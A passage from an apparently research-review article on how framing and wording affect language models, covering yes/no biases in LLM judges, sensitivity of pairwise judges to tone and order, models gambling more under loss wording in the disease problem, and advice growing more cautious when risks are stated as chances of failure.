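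OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, again without reasoning, showed the opposite pattern. Its yes/no contrast was only −0.08, so it would have passed the usual check, but its verdict attachment was +0.42. With everything else balanced, it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 also had a small contrast, with a verdict attachment of +0.26 or +0.32 depending on the reasoning setting. According to Huang, the yes/no format can give a near-zero result even when a model is biased towards the affirmative verdict. Verdict and word always go together in that format, so an opposing bias towards the word "no" could cancel the first bias.

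The result for Luna held when Huang replaced the letters with other labels, such as 1 and 2 or plus and minus signs, but not in a follow-up that changed the question more thoroughly. The follow-up replaced the "approve" and "oppose" pair with two full questions. "Yes" endorsed the rule-breaking course in one and the rule-following course in the other. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with all intervals including zero, while the pull towards the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29.

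Luna's attachment therefore seems to depend heavily on the verbs "approve" and "oppose", and we shouldn't treat it as a general preference for saying yes. Huang didn't run this follow-up on Sonnet 5. The finding about surface habits is better supported, because the tendency towards "no" in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 grew stronger under the new questions.

Requesting more reasoning had mixed effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's contrast 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's contrast barely changed, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. For GPT-5.4-mini, a low reasoning setting increased the contrast from +0.01 to +0.19. Models also don't always reason when asked to, and Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of calls at its low setting.

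The models' underlying judgments do appear fairly stable despite these habits. Huang also collected their decisions as free-text responses, then used two other models to classify them. Both classifiers found the same clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 responses. Across dilemmas, these decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings.

### Susceptibility and decisiveness

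A small average bias can mean that a model resists wording, or merely that the test contained few close calls. Huang tried to tell these apart by fitting a curve to each model's answers. The probability of endorsing the rule-breaking course is

σ((θ + m)/s) under one version, and σ((θ − m)/s) under the other,

where σ is the logistic function and θ is the model's stance. The parameter m is susceptibility, the distance by which the wording or the order shifts the model's tipping point. The parameter s measures decisiveness. When s is small, the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other as its stance crosses the tipping point, and when s is large, it switches gradually.

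Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a tiny average bias because only three of the 18 dilemmas were near its tipping point, where wording matters most. Its fitted values for the pull of the word were m = −0.058 and s = 0.049. On a dilemma where its stance is exactly balanced, the formula gives probabilities of about 23% and 77% under the two versions, a difference of more than 50 points. At a stance of +0.5, both probabilities are almost 100%. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning also had a tiny average bias, but 17 dilemmas were near its tipping point, so its result is much better evidence that the wording had little effect.

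Testing a judge on easy cases would therefore miss most of its sensitivity. If the same applies to framing, a judge could give the same verdicts on obviously good or bad medical advice however it is worded, yet still depend on wording when two treatments are closely matched, which is when a developer most needs a careful judge.

The formula predicts averages better than individual answers. Huang fitted it to Haiku 4.5, then predicted the model's answers to ten new dilemmas. The predicted average effect of the word was −0.44, close to the observed −0.49. Across individual dilemmas, however, the correlation between predicted and observed effects was only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. Reusing the old average would have predicted the position effect more accurately than the formula did.

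### Do models react to rewording as people do?

Neither experiment gave people the same reworded questions. Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) tested both people and models in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, using a dataset called WildFrame. They took 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative, and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment. For example, "I love it!" might become "I love it! But it's too expensive". Five crowd workers then judged whether each full statement was positive or negative overall, and eleven language models did the same, with "neutral" as an extra option.

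GPT-3.5's judgments had the lowest correlation with people's, at 0.52, followed by GPT-4o's at 0.57. GPT-5-mini's correlation was 0.61. People and models, except GPT-4o, changed sides more often when a positive clause followed a negative statement than when a negative clause followed a positive one.

A correlation of 0.61 is moderate, with one set of judgments accounting for about 37% of the variation in the other. Noise in the human ratings probably lowers the figure somewhat, since only five people rated each statement. Some crowd workers may also have used language models to answer, which would raise it. Lior and colleagues checked for this and found only one worker whose answers were suspiciously closer to the models' than to other people's.

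Some disagreements between people and GPT-5-mini were systematic. People treated "too expensive" as a minor caveat to "I love it!", but the model labeled the statement negative. When a description of childhood trauma ended with a remark about resilience and growth, people often accepted the positive ending, but the model didn't.

The larger problem is that the two descriptions state different facts. A high price is new information, so someone who likes the product less after learning about it hasn't made a mistake. WildFrame therefore measures whether models weigh good and bad points as people do, which a judge of customer reviews should do. It doesn't show whether models respond as people do to "200 saved" and "400 die".

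A side experiment in the same study tested rewording more directly by paraphrasing the added clauses while keeping their facts the same. The models kept their original positive or negative label just over 70% of the time, and some of the labels that changed only moved to "neutral". People didn't rate the paraphrases, so we don't know whether their labels would have changed less often.

### When the judge compares two answers

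A judge's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" matters most when it grades one output at a time. When it chooses between answer A and answer B, neither option is a "no", so a tendency to say "no" can't affect the choice. The wording of the answers still can.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on 15 AI judges that were current in October 2026. Seven were ordinary language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The other eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. A typical one costs 37 times less than a 2026 language-model judge, so developers may well use them to produce labels in bulk.

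Each of the twelve tests changed the prompt, for example by reordering the answers or adding a claim that most people preferred one of them. In nearly all the tests, the change should not have affected the verdict. The researchers also sent the original prompts twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed on repetition, so that ordinary inconsistency wouldn't count as bias. By this measure, every typed decision model was biased in at least three tests.

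None of the twelve tests used gain and loss wording or negated the question. In the closest test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer was the rewritten one, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were about as sensitive to tone.

This probably overstates the effect of tone itself. Both answers in each original pair were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. Rewriting that answer in an emotional tone could easily have made it less clear, in which case the judges were partly right to mark it down. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none.

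Newer language models are less affected by the order of the two answers. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 beyond chance in the two 2024 judges, but at most six in the 2026 ones. All eight typed decision models still showed this bias, despite instructions to ignore the order. Changing the order of "yes" and "no" is a different test, so it may still affect verdicts.

As in Huang's experiment, close calls changed most often. In most tests, about 30% of a typed decision model's verdicts changed when it had given its original choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. The exception was emotional tone, which changed even confident verdicts, so a developer who reviewed only the uncertain ones would miss those changes.

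Rewording can also move the probability behind a verdict without changing the verdict. In several tests, including the one on tone, a typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 while its verdict stayed the same on roughly a fifth of prompts. Such shifts would be harmless if the developer kept only the verdicts, but training a policy on the probabilities would carry them into the reward.

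Combining the two kinds of judge may not help much, because one would often repeat the other's error. They tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the prompts' estimated effects on each kind.

Judges saw Wu's false claims after choosing an answer, but context can also affect the first verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues found that judges became more lenient when told that low scores would have harsh consequences for the graded model.

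### The missing comparison

None of these experiments asked a judge to compare two answers that describe the same risk, one as gains and the other as losses. A simple test would use pairs like the two surgery answers in the lung cancer example, where one gives survivors after five years and the other gives deaths. Researchers could show each pair in both orders and repeat some prompts unchanged to measure chance variation, as Lukassen and colleagues did.

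A judge with no preference would pick each wording half the time. If a judge picks one wording more often, the measured rate would replace the made-up 60% in the earlier calculation of how training amplifies a preference for survival wording. However, a judge could prefer survival wording simply because it is more tactful.

A second set of pairs could show whether wording overrides the advice. The judge would compare an answer that recommends surgery and counts survivors with one that recommends radiation and counts deaths, then compare the same recommendations with the wordings swapped. The researchers could vary the survival figures until the judge was almost evenly split between the treatments when both answers used the same wording, because sensitivity is easiest to see in close calls.

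## Does loss wording make language models gamble?

In 2023 Binz and Schulz reported that GPT-3, an early large language model, showed the framing effect on classic decision problems. Conversational models from 2024 and 2025 still show it, often more strongly than people do. Reasoning models seem much less affected, but most of the evidence on them comes from choices where one option has a higher expected value (the average outcome, weighted by probability), whereas the two programmes in the disease problem have the same expected value.

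### Six models that answered directly

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand used four scenarios: a disease outbreak threatening 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund at risk, a storm threatening 600 units of city equipment, and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest. The sure option always saved a third of what was at risk, while the gamble saved either all of it or none. The gamble's chance of success was one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and somewhere between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire.

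The original outbreak and fund scenarios used gain wording, while the storm and wildfire scenarios used loss wording, so topic alone could have produced a difference in choices. The researchers therefore added a mirrored version of each scenario with the opposite wording. In the mirrored outbreak, for example, the sure option was worded as 400 people dying instead of 200 being saved. They also added two paraphrases of each original. Each model answered every version 30 times under each condition, which gave 11,519 usable choices. The models replied with a single letter and no reasoning. The sure option appeared as A or B at random, so a habit of picking "A" couldn't create a difference between gain and loss wording.

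In some conditions, the models could read extra information on "cards" before choosing. The table includes the original and mirrored scenarios but excludes the paraphrases, so each topic counts equally under both wordings.

| Model | Sure option with no cards, gain / loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
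| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

With no cards, all six models gambled more under loss wording, and the majority choice reversed in four of them. Most of the gaps were well above the 22 to 28 points typical of people.

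That comparison needs care, because running one model 30 times is more like asking one person 30 times than like asking 30 people. As Huang's formula showed for yes/no questions, a decisive model can switch almost completely after a small shift in its tipping point. Anyone using Llama 4 Maverick would get very different answers from the two wordings, but the 79-point gap doesn't mean that loss wording affects the model three times as strongly as it affects a typical person.

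The gap also depended on the exact wording. With no cards, it varied between the original wording and its paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The study's confidence intervals reflect variation between repeated runs of these prompts, so they don't measure how the models would respond to a new scenario.

### What happened when the models could read more

The seven cards in each scenario covered the options' benefits and side effects, what they would cost, how soon and how reliably they would work, whom they would affect, and the worst that could happen. Every card gave one line to the sure option and another to the gamble. A model saw the scenario and the card names, chose up to two, three or four cards, read them, and then picked an option.

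Every model's gap was smaller with two cards than with none. But the whole confidence interval fell within the 10-point threshold from Chandramouli and Gernand's analysis plan in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

Most cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so the smaller gaps don't show that the models became less sensitive to wording. In the outbreak scenario, the sure programme worked immediately and had mild, well-documented side effects, while the gamble took about two weeks and had unknown side effects if extended to everyone. Only the benefits card pointed to an advantage of the gamble. When the models could open three or four cards, they read the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs.

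The models already chose the sure option almost every time under gain wording, so a push towards that option could noticeably change their choices only under loss wording. Suppose the cards raised the log-odds of the sure option by 3 under both wordings. GPT-4.1's share of sure choices under loss wording would rise from 38% to over 90%, and the gap between its shares under the two wordings would fall from 62 points to under 10, even though the wording would still change the log-odds by as much as before.

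Something like this appears to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a regression that included the paraphrases, loss wording lowered the log-odds of the sure option by 2.1 both with no cards and with four cards. The percentage gap shrank because the share of choices for the sure option moved closer to 100%. The equivalent figures for most other models are hard to interpret because some of them chose the sure option in every gain-worded run.

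A change in format might also explain the drop between no cards and two cards. With no cards, the model answered in one turn, but with cards it first replied with card names and then chose an option. From two cards to four, the format stayed the same, and the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. With four cards, GPT-4o-mini read more reasons to avoid the gamble than with two, yet it took the gamble more often under loss wording. The worst-case card, which describes outcomes as losses, might have reinforced the loss frame. But GPT-4o-mini also read that card under gain wording, where it almost always chose the sure option.

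For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described in deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% for both models in every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak, their gaps were at most 3 points. The mention of deaths or the resemblance to the textbook problem could explain this. The two outbreak versions also leave out different information, since the original never mentions the 400 who die.

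The researchers gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards one at a time. When students opened at most one card, they chose the sure option in 77 of 112 gain-worded cases and 105 of 213 loss-worded cases, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, neither clearly different from zero.

We can't conclude that reading the cards protected the students, because they chose how many to open, and the more careful students may have opened more. The gain scenarios also always came first, so students may have been tired and opened fewer cards by the time they reached the loss scenarios. Combining all 792 decisions, regardless of how many cards the students opened, avoids part of this problem. The students' gap was then about 11 points, although topic and order could still account for some of it.

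### Reasoning models and expected value

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an imaginary agent that always maximises expected value, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Gain and loss framing hardly affected reasoning models, but it affected conversational models more than it affected people.

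This finding depends on an unusual definition of framing. The study used three pairs of options, only one of which included a sure outcome, offering 3,500 for certain or an 80% chance of 5,000. The amounts were winnings in the gain version and losses in the loss version. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so choosing differently between the versions isn't a framing effect in the sense of the disease problem.

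The researchers measured frame consistency as

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share of runs in which the model chose a particular option, such as the gamble. The formula rewards a chooser who reverses between gains and losses. That makes sense for an agent that maximises expected value. It should gamble for gains, because 80% of 5,000 is 4,000, and accept the sure loss, because losing 3,500 is better than losing 4,000 on average. But other choosers can also get a perfect score on this pair:

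| Chooser | Gambles for gains | Gambles for losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Follows prospect theory | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A person who follows the classic pattern, avoiding risk for gains and seeking it for losses, is perfectly consistent by this measure. A group of people who split evenly is also perfectly consistent. In the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the human data, people's choices were almost random when the explicit options were losses. People's higher score therefore isn't good evidence that wording affects them less than it affects conversational models.

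Answer order may also have lowered the conversational models' scores. Ge and colleagues found that order strongly influenced these models. A model that always picks the option listed first would choose the same option in both versions and score zero, without reacting to gains or losses.

The result for reasoning models is more informative, because their choices matched expected value in both versions. On the pair with a sure outcome, a model that followed expected value exactly would gamble for gains and take the sure loss, the opposite of the usual human pattern. So losses probably don't make reasoning models gamble on problems like these. But there were only three pairs, and in every problem one option had a higher expected value than the other.

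### Does training in mathematics make the difference?

To find out what separates the two groups, Ge and colleagues compared related open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. The same split appeared between the conversational and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. When the prompt gave explicit probabilities, a four-parameter version of prospect theory fitted the reasoning versions' choices with correlations of at least 0.99, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the conversational versions.

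The researchers conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference. The comparisons support this, but the models in each pair also differ in whether they work through the problem before choosing. The Olmo results suggest that this second difference matters. Olmo's conversational version started from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, and that checkpoint already chose like a reasoning model. Further training on conversational examples made the model's choices less predictable, so having learned to reason was apparently not enough to keep it choosing that way.

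Later Olmo checkpoints showed no systematic change after preference training with DPO or after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues therefore suspect that the two versions diverged during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers.

When the study also asked models to explain their choices, a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but a mathematical explanation often helped less. These results don't show whether reasoning before choosing would help, because the prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, and a model may have chosen before explaining.

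Reasoning models also relied on stated probabilities. When the researchers replaced these with lists of past payoffs, the choices of most open reasoning models moved much further from expected value, while those of the best commercial models changed less.

### When the probabilities move but the choice doesn't

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe AI, on the original disease problem and an edited scenario. The paper used both wordings and both answer orders for each scenario, with 250 responses per combination.

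Jev almost always chose the sure option. In the original problem, it chose the sure option in all 500 responses to the gain wording and 485 of the 500 responses to the loss wording, a gap of 3 percentage points. It chose the gamble only when the gamble was listed first. In the edited scenario, it chose the sure option in all 1,000 responses.

But in the original problem, loss wording raised the probability that Jev assigned to choosing the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points. We can estimate these probabilities from Jev's confidence scores, because with two options the confidence is twice the higher probability minus one. Confidence was about 90% under gain wording, which means a probability of about 95% for the sure option. It fell to 16–25% under loss wording, which means a probability of about 60%, so Jev still chose the sure option but was close to a tie.

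If a developer trained a reward model to reproduce these probabilities, the sure option's reward lead over the gamble would fall from about 2.9 under gain wording to 0.4 under loss wording. A system that acts automatically when a probability exceeds 80% and otherwise asks a person would act if the outcomes were described as lives saved, but would ask a person if they were described as deaths.

In the edited scenario, loss wording had the opposite effect. It lowered the gamble's probability by 14 points when the sure option came first and by 7 when the gamble did, so the model became more confident in the sure option. With only one edited scenario, we can't tell which change caused the reversal. The new content may have caused it, or Jev may have learned a response to the original problem that doesn't carry over to others.

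### Are the models repeating a textbook result?

The disease problem and its usual result appear in many textbooks and papers. A model could therefore gamble under loss wording because it was trained on text reporting that people do. The Jev study also tested a well-known probability puzzle. Jev answered it correctly in all 500 responses, but got an edited version wrong in all 500 and was wrong 54% of the time across 30 further versions. A test using only the familiar puzzle would have made Jev look far more reliable than it is, though these results don't prove that Jev memorised it.

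Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the role of familiarity. He gave gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, either the textbook problem or a problem with the same structure about an invented logistics failure. Some prompts told the model which psychological effect the study was about, and others presented the choice as a routine task. The gap was about 2 points on both problems when the prompt didn't name the effect, but 62 points on the textbook problem and 79 on the invented one when it did.

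The gap was larger on the invented problem, but if the model had been recalling the published percentages, it should have been larger on the textbook problem. The model may instead have learned how people are supposed to behave in framing experiments and imitated that behavior when the prompt cued it. The larger gap on the invented problem is weak evidence on its own, because Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

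The near-zero gaps could also conceal a modest effect, because with no cue the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings. A prompt describing the model as sceptical and independent-minded partly addresses this problem. It moved the model's choices close to 50% under both wordings, where a framing effect should be easy to detect. The gap was still only 4 points on the textbook problem, and it was −14 on the invented one, so a single sentence about personality could reverse the direction of the effect. When the prompt also named the effect, the model gambled more under gain wording than under loss wording.

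The six conversational models may have shown large gaps because Chandramouli and Gernand told them that they were participants in a decision-making study. That is a weaker hint than naming the framing effect, but it could still have prompted the models to act like human participants. Presenting the same scenarios as ordinary requests for help would show how much the hint mattered. Recall of one famous problem can't explain the gaps, since they also appeared in scenarios about reserve funds, storms and wildfires.

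Models can pick up biases from scientific reports included in the prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B research papers on loss aversion and then offered them bets on a coin toss. The models' loss aversion varied with the strength the paper reported, even though the papers described it as a bias. But the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which makes copying more likely. The experiment also tested loss aversion, which doesn't explain the reversal in the disease problem. It makes it more plausible that descriptions of framing experiments in training data encourage the framing effect, but it doesn't show that they do.

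### What changes with newer models?

The evidence for large framing gaps comes from models at least a generation old. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15. The researchers then estimated how large the sure amount had to be for the model to switch to it from the gamble.

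GPT-4.1 was much more risk-averse than the later models. It switched at about 7.6 tokens, so it would give up a lot of expected value for certainty. This fits the card study, where it always chose the sure option under gain wording. GPT-5.1 switched at about 9.3 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which is as close to expected value as the test could measure.

The newer models also responded less to changes in the prompt. The researchers tested 37 rewrites of the problem, such as replacing a 50% chance with "5 in 10 times", and 31 versions that added a sentence of extra information. With the most variable fifth of the results left out, these changes barely moved the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but Claude Opus 5's shifted by about 0.9 tokens for each kind of change.

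Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models have become more stable because they increasingly calculate expected value, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded. Older models came closer to expected value when they could reason in writing or see all the sure amounts together, which supports this explanation. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that five other recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, behaved similarly, taking the gamble on at least 94% of trials where it had the higher expected value and on at most 10% of trials where it had the lower.

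Reasoning may help less with questions that can't be answered by calculation. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. Across six cognitive biases, the reasoning models were no less biased, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. For framing, all seven models' average ratings shifted in the opposite direction from that expected in people, by about a third of the scale overall.

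This doesn't contradict the results on gambling, because Kraishan used five items from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, whose framing test measures attribute framing. The reversal also conflicts with that benchmark's results on earlier models, for reasons Kraishan couldn't identify. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that reasoning removes every effect of wording.

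Expected value can't settle the disease problem either. In the token experiment, GPT-5.6 switched between 9 and 10 tokens, so it took the sure amount when the two options were worth the same. The models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* also preferred the sure option at a tie. But neither study described the same outcomes both as gains and as losses, and Mikaelson and colleagues expect models to show framing effects in such a test. Loss wording could still make newer models more likely to gamble when the options are worth the same.

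The token method could measure this. Researchers could give one programme a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people and vary the number the other saves for certain, describing the outcomes as survivors in one version and deaths in the other. If a model switched to the sure programme at 195 survivors under gain wording and 205 under loss wording, its framing gap at 200 could be 100 points, even though the wording moved the switching point by only about ten lives. If the switching points were 150 and 250, the gap at 200 would be the same, but the wording would have moved the switching point by 100 lives.

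## Does loss wording make a model's advice more cautious?

In the disease problem, the wording describes both programmes. But people who want advice from an AI system often mention only one course of action, such as an investment or a treatment, and ask whether to take it. Models advise against it more often when people give its chance of failure instead of the equivalent chance of success. So loss wording usually makes this kind of advice more cautious, even though it makes many models gamble in the disease problem.

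The main evidence comes from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which used 240 scenarios, 60 each on healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted the scenarios, and the researchers selected and revised the best. In each scenario, someone is considering an action with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. The gain wording gave the chance of that outcome, and the loss wording gave the chance that it would not happen. A third version, which the researchers called neutral, gave the "estimated probability of a positive outcome".

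Seven models answered all 2,880 prompts, each in a separate conversation. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the action's risk and their own confidence from 1 to 5, and explain briefly.

### One matched pair

In one scenario, a person with $20,000 in savings is considering investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. At the lowest probability level, the person writes in the gain version that the investment has a 20% chance of leading to a positive financial outcome, and in the loss version that it has an 80% chance of not leading to one. Both versions end with "What should I do?"

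To illustrate the most common kind of change, suppose a model answers "uncertain" to the gain version, with a risk rating of 4, and "no" to the loss version, with a risk rating of 5. Zhang and colleagues would count this pair as a change of category, with a risk shift of +1. They would not count it as a direct reversal, which requires a "yes" under one wording and a "no" under the other.

The prompt doesn't state how much the person would make if the startup succeeded. If failure cost them the whole $8,000, success would have to return $40,000 for the investment to break even on average. A model could reasonably answer "uncertain" because it doesn't know the return, or "no" because $8,000 is a lot for this person to risk. But the loss version adds no fact that would justify switching between these answers.

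### How often did the advice change?

The main analysis covers 6,644 groups, each containing one model's answers to the three versions of a scenario at one probability level. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 groups, or 32.4%. It reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups, or 0.63%.

In 1,301 groups, the recommendation went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". The other changes were 129 groups where the advice was more favourable under loss wording and the 42 reversals, which could have been in either direction. At least 92% of the changes were therefore towards refusing the action.

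| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversals | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models, raises the average considerably. The other six changed their recommendations in about 27% of groups. A test for direct reversals alone would have shown no effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, although more than a fifth of its recommendations changed.

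Models rated the action only 0.285 points riskier on average under loss wording. A small shift can still change many recommendations, because a three-way answer has two boundaries, between "yes" and "uncertain" and between "uncertain" and "no". As with the close calls in Huang's yes/no experiment, the number of changes probably depends on how many scenarios lie near a boundary, so the 32% from this set of scenarios may not hold for advice in general.

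The rise in risk ratings shrank as success became more likely, from 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success to 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. One possible reason is that the loss version states the chance of failure, while a model reading the gain version has to work it out. Stating an 80% chance of failure could raise the risk rating much more than stating a 20% chance.

Under loss wording, the models were more cautious in that they advised against the risk more often, but less cautious in that they held back from a firm recommendation less often. On balance, they answered "uncertain" in roughly 500 to 750 fewer groups than under gain wording. They also rated their own confidence 0.35 points higher. This difference was largest, at 0.79 points, when the chance of success was 20%. At 80%, confidence was slightly lower under loss wording.

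We can't tell from the experiment whether loss wording makes advice more cautious or gain wording makes it less cautious. The neutral version isn't a proper baseline, because it also states the chance of a good outcome. The loss version describes a gain that fails to happen, which is milder than a loss such as "400 people will die". An investment that doesn't lead to a positive outcome might break even. Some of the effect may therefore come from the word "not" rather than from any mention of loss.

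### Would repeating the prompt change the advice as much?

Models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so Zhang and colleagues measured this variation separately. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recommendations differed in 7.1% of comparisons between two runs with the same wording and in 34.3% of comparisons between a gain-worded run and a loss-worded run, so chance variation can't explain most of the disagreement between gain and loss wording.

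The conversational style made little difference on average. In matched pairs of runs, the recommendation changed between gain and loss wording 36.8% of the time with the original templates and 34.2% of the time with the conversational prompts.

The results for individual models were less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendations changed in 14.1% of the conversational pairs, less than half its rate in the main experiment, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 22.8% to 32.0%. The follow-up used different phrasing and far fewer scenarios, and either could explain these changes, so we shouldn't put much weight on the order of the models in the table.

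Three people also rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which model or wording had produced them. On average, they rated responses under loss wording as presenting the action as riskier (3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.24 under gain wording). They also rated these responses as more directive (3.55 compared with 3.23), counting firm advice against an action as directive. They found no significant difference in how certain the responses sounded, despite the models' higher confidence ratings.

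This suggests that readers can see the effect of wording and that it isn't just an artifact of the models' numerical ratings. But the raters agreed with each other only moderately. They may also have been able to guess which wording a model was given, because its explanation could repeat the "80% chance" of failure from the prompt.

### Why does loss wording make models gamble in one test and refuse in the other?

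In the disease problem, loss wording describes the sure option as certain deaths and the gamble as a chance that nobody dies, so the gamble looks like a way to avoid those deaths. In the startup scenario, the loss-worded prompt describes only the investment and gives no outcome for keeping the money, so there is no sure loss to weigh against the 80% chance of failure.

This explanation fits Levin and colleagues' distinction between risky-choice and attribute framing. In attribute framing, people usually rate a thing lower when it is described negatively. An action's chance of success is one of its attributes, so describing that chance negatively should make the action look worse. Zhang and colleagues call their manipulation gain–loss framing, but it is closer to attribute framing than to the disease problem. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* also treats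 it as a test of advice, separate from choices between a sure option and a gamble.

Prospect theory explains the result less well. If a model evaluated both investing and refusing against a reference point of making a profit, refusing would be a certain loss, because someone who doesn't invest can't profit from the startup. Investing would offer a chance to avoid that loss, so loss wording should encourage it. The models' shift towards "no" suggests that they evaluated the investment by its description but didn't evaluate refusal in the same way.

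The evaluative polarity account can predict both directions. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes this account, in which people choose the option whose wording sounds more pleasant, without setting a reference point or calculating with the probabilities. Under loss wording, the description of the gamble in the disease problem includes the pleasant phrase "nobody will die". The investment's description has no pleasant phrase like this, and nothing unpleasant is said about refusing it.

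The effect of loss wording depends on more than whether it covers both options. In the lung cancer problem, it describes both surgery and radiation, yet it makes people less likely to choose surgery, the treatment with the immediate risk. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw only mortality figures were less inclined to choose surgery than people who saw survival figures or both. Since the group that saw both also leaned more towards surgery, the mortality wording may have changed people's choices more than the survival wording did.

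Language models have shown the same pattern. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to act as clinicians and make medical recommendations. The models recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when the case gave survival statistics, and less often when it gave mortality statistics.

These results suggest that loss wording favours whichever option seems to offer an escape from the loss. In the disease problem, the gamble might prevent every death. In the lung cancer problem, radiation avoids the risk of dying from surgery. In the startup scenario, keeping the money avoids a failed investment. But this rule is based on these results, so confirming it would require correctly predicting the result of a new experiment.

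Research on people gives some support to the idea that framing effects come from mismatched descriptions of the options. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 combinations of descriptions on samples of 906 and 521 people. Differences in how positive the descriptions were, or in their gist, explained much of the variation in people's willingness to take risks. But a considerable framing effect remained when the design balanced the descriptions, so mismatches can't be the whole explanation.

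Attribute framing also doesn't always affect models the way it affects people, as the reversal in Kraishan's small study showed. So we can't predict the direction of the effect just by classifying a test as attribute framing.

### Could the user's wording be a reason to change the advice?

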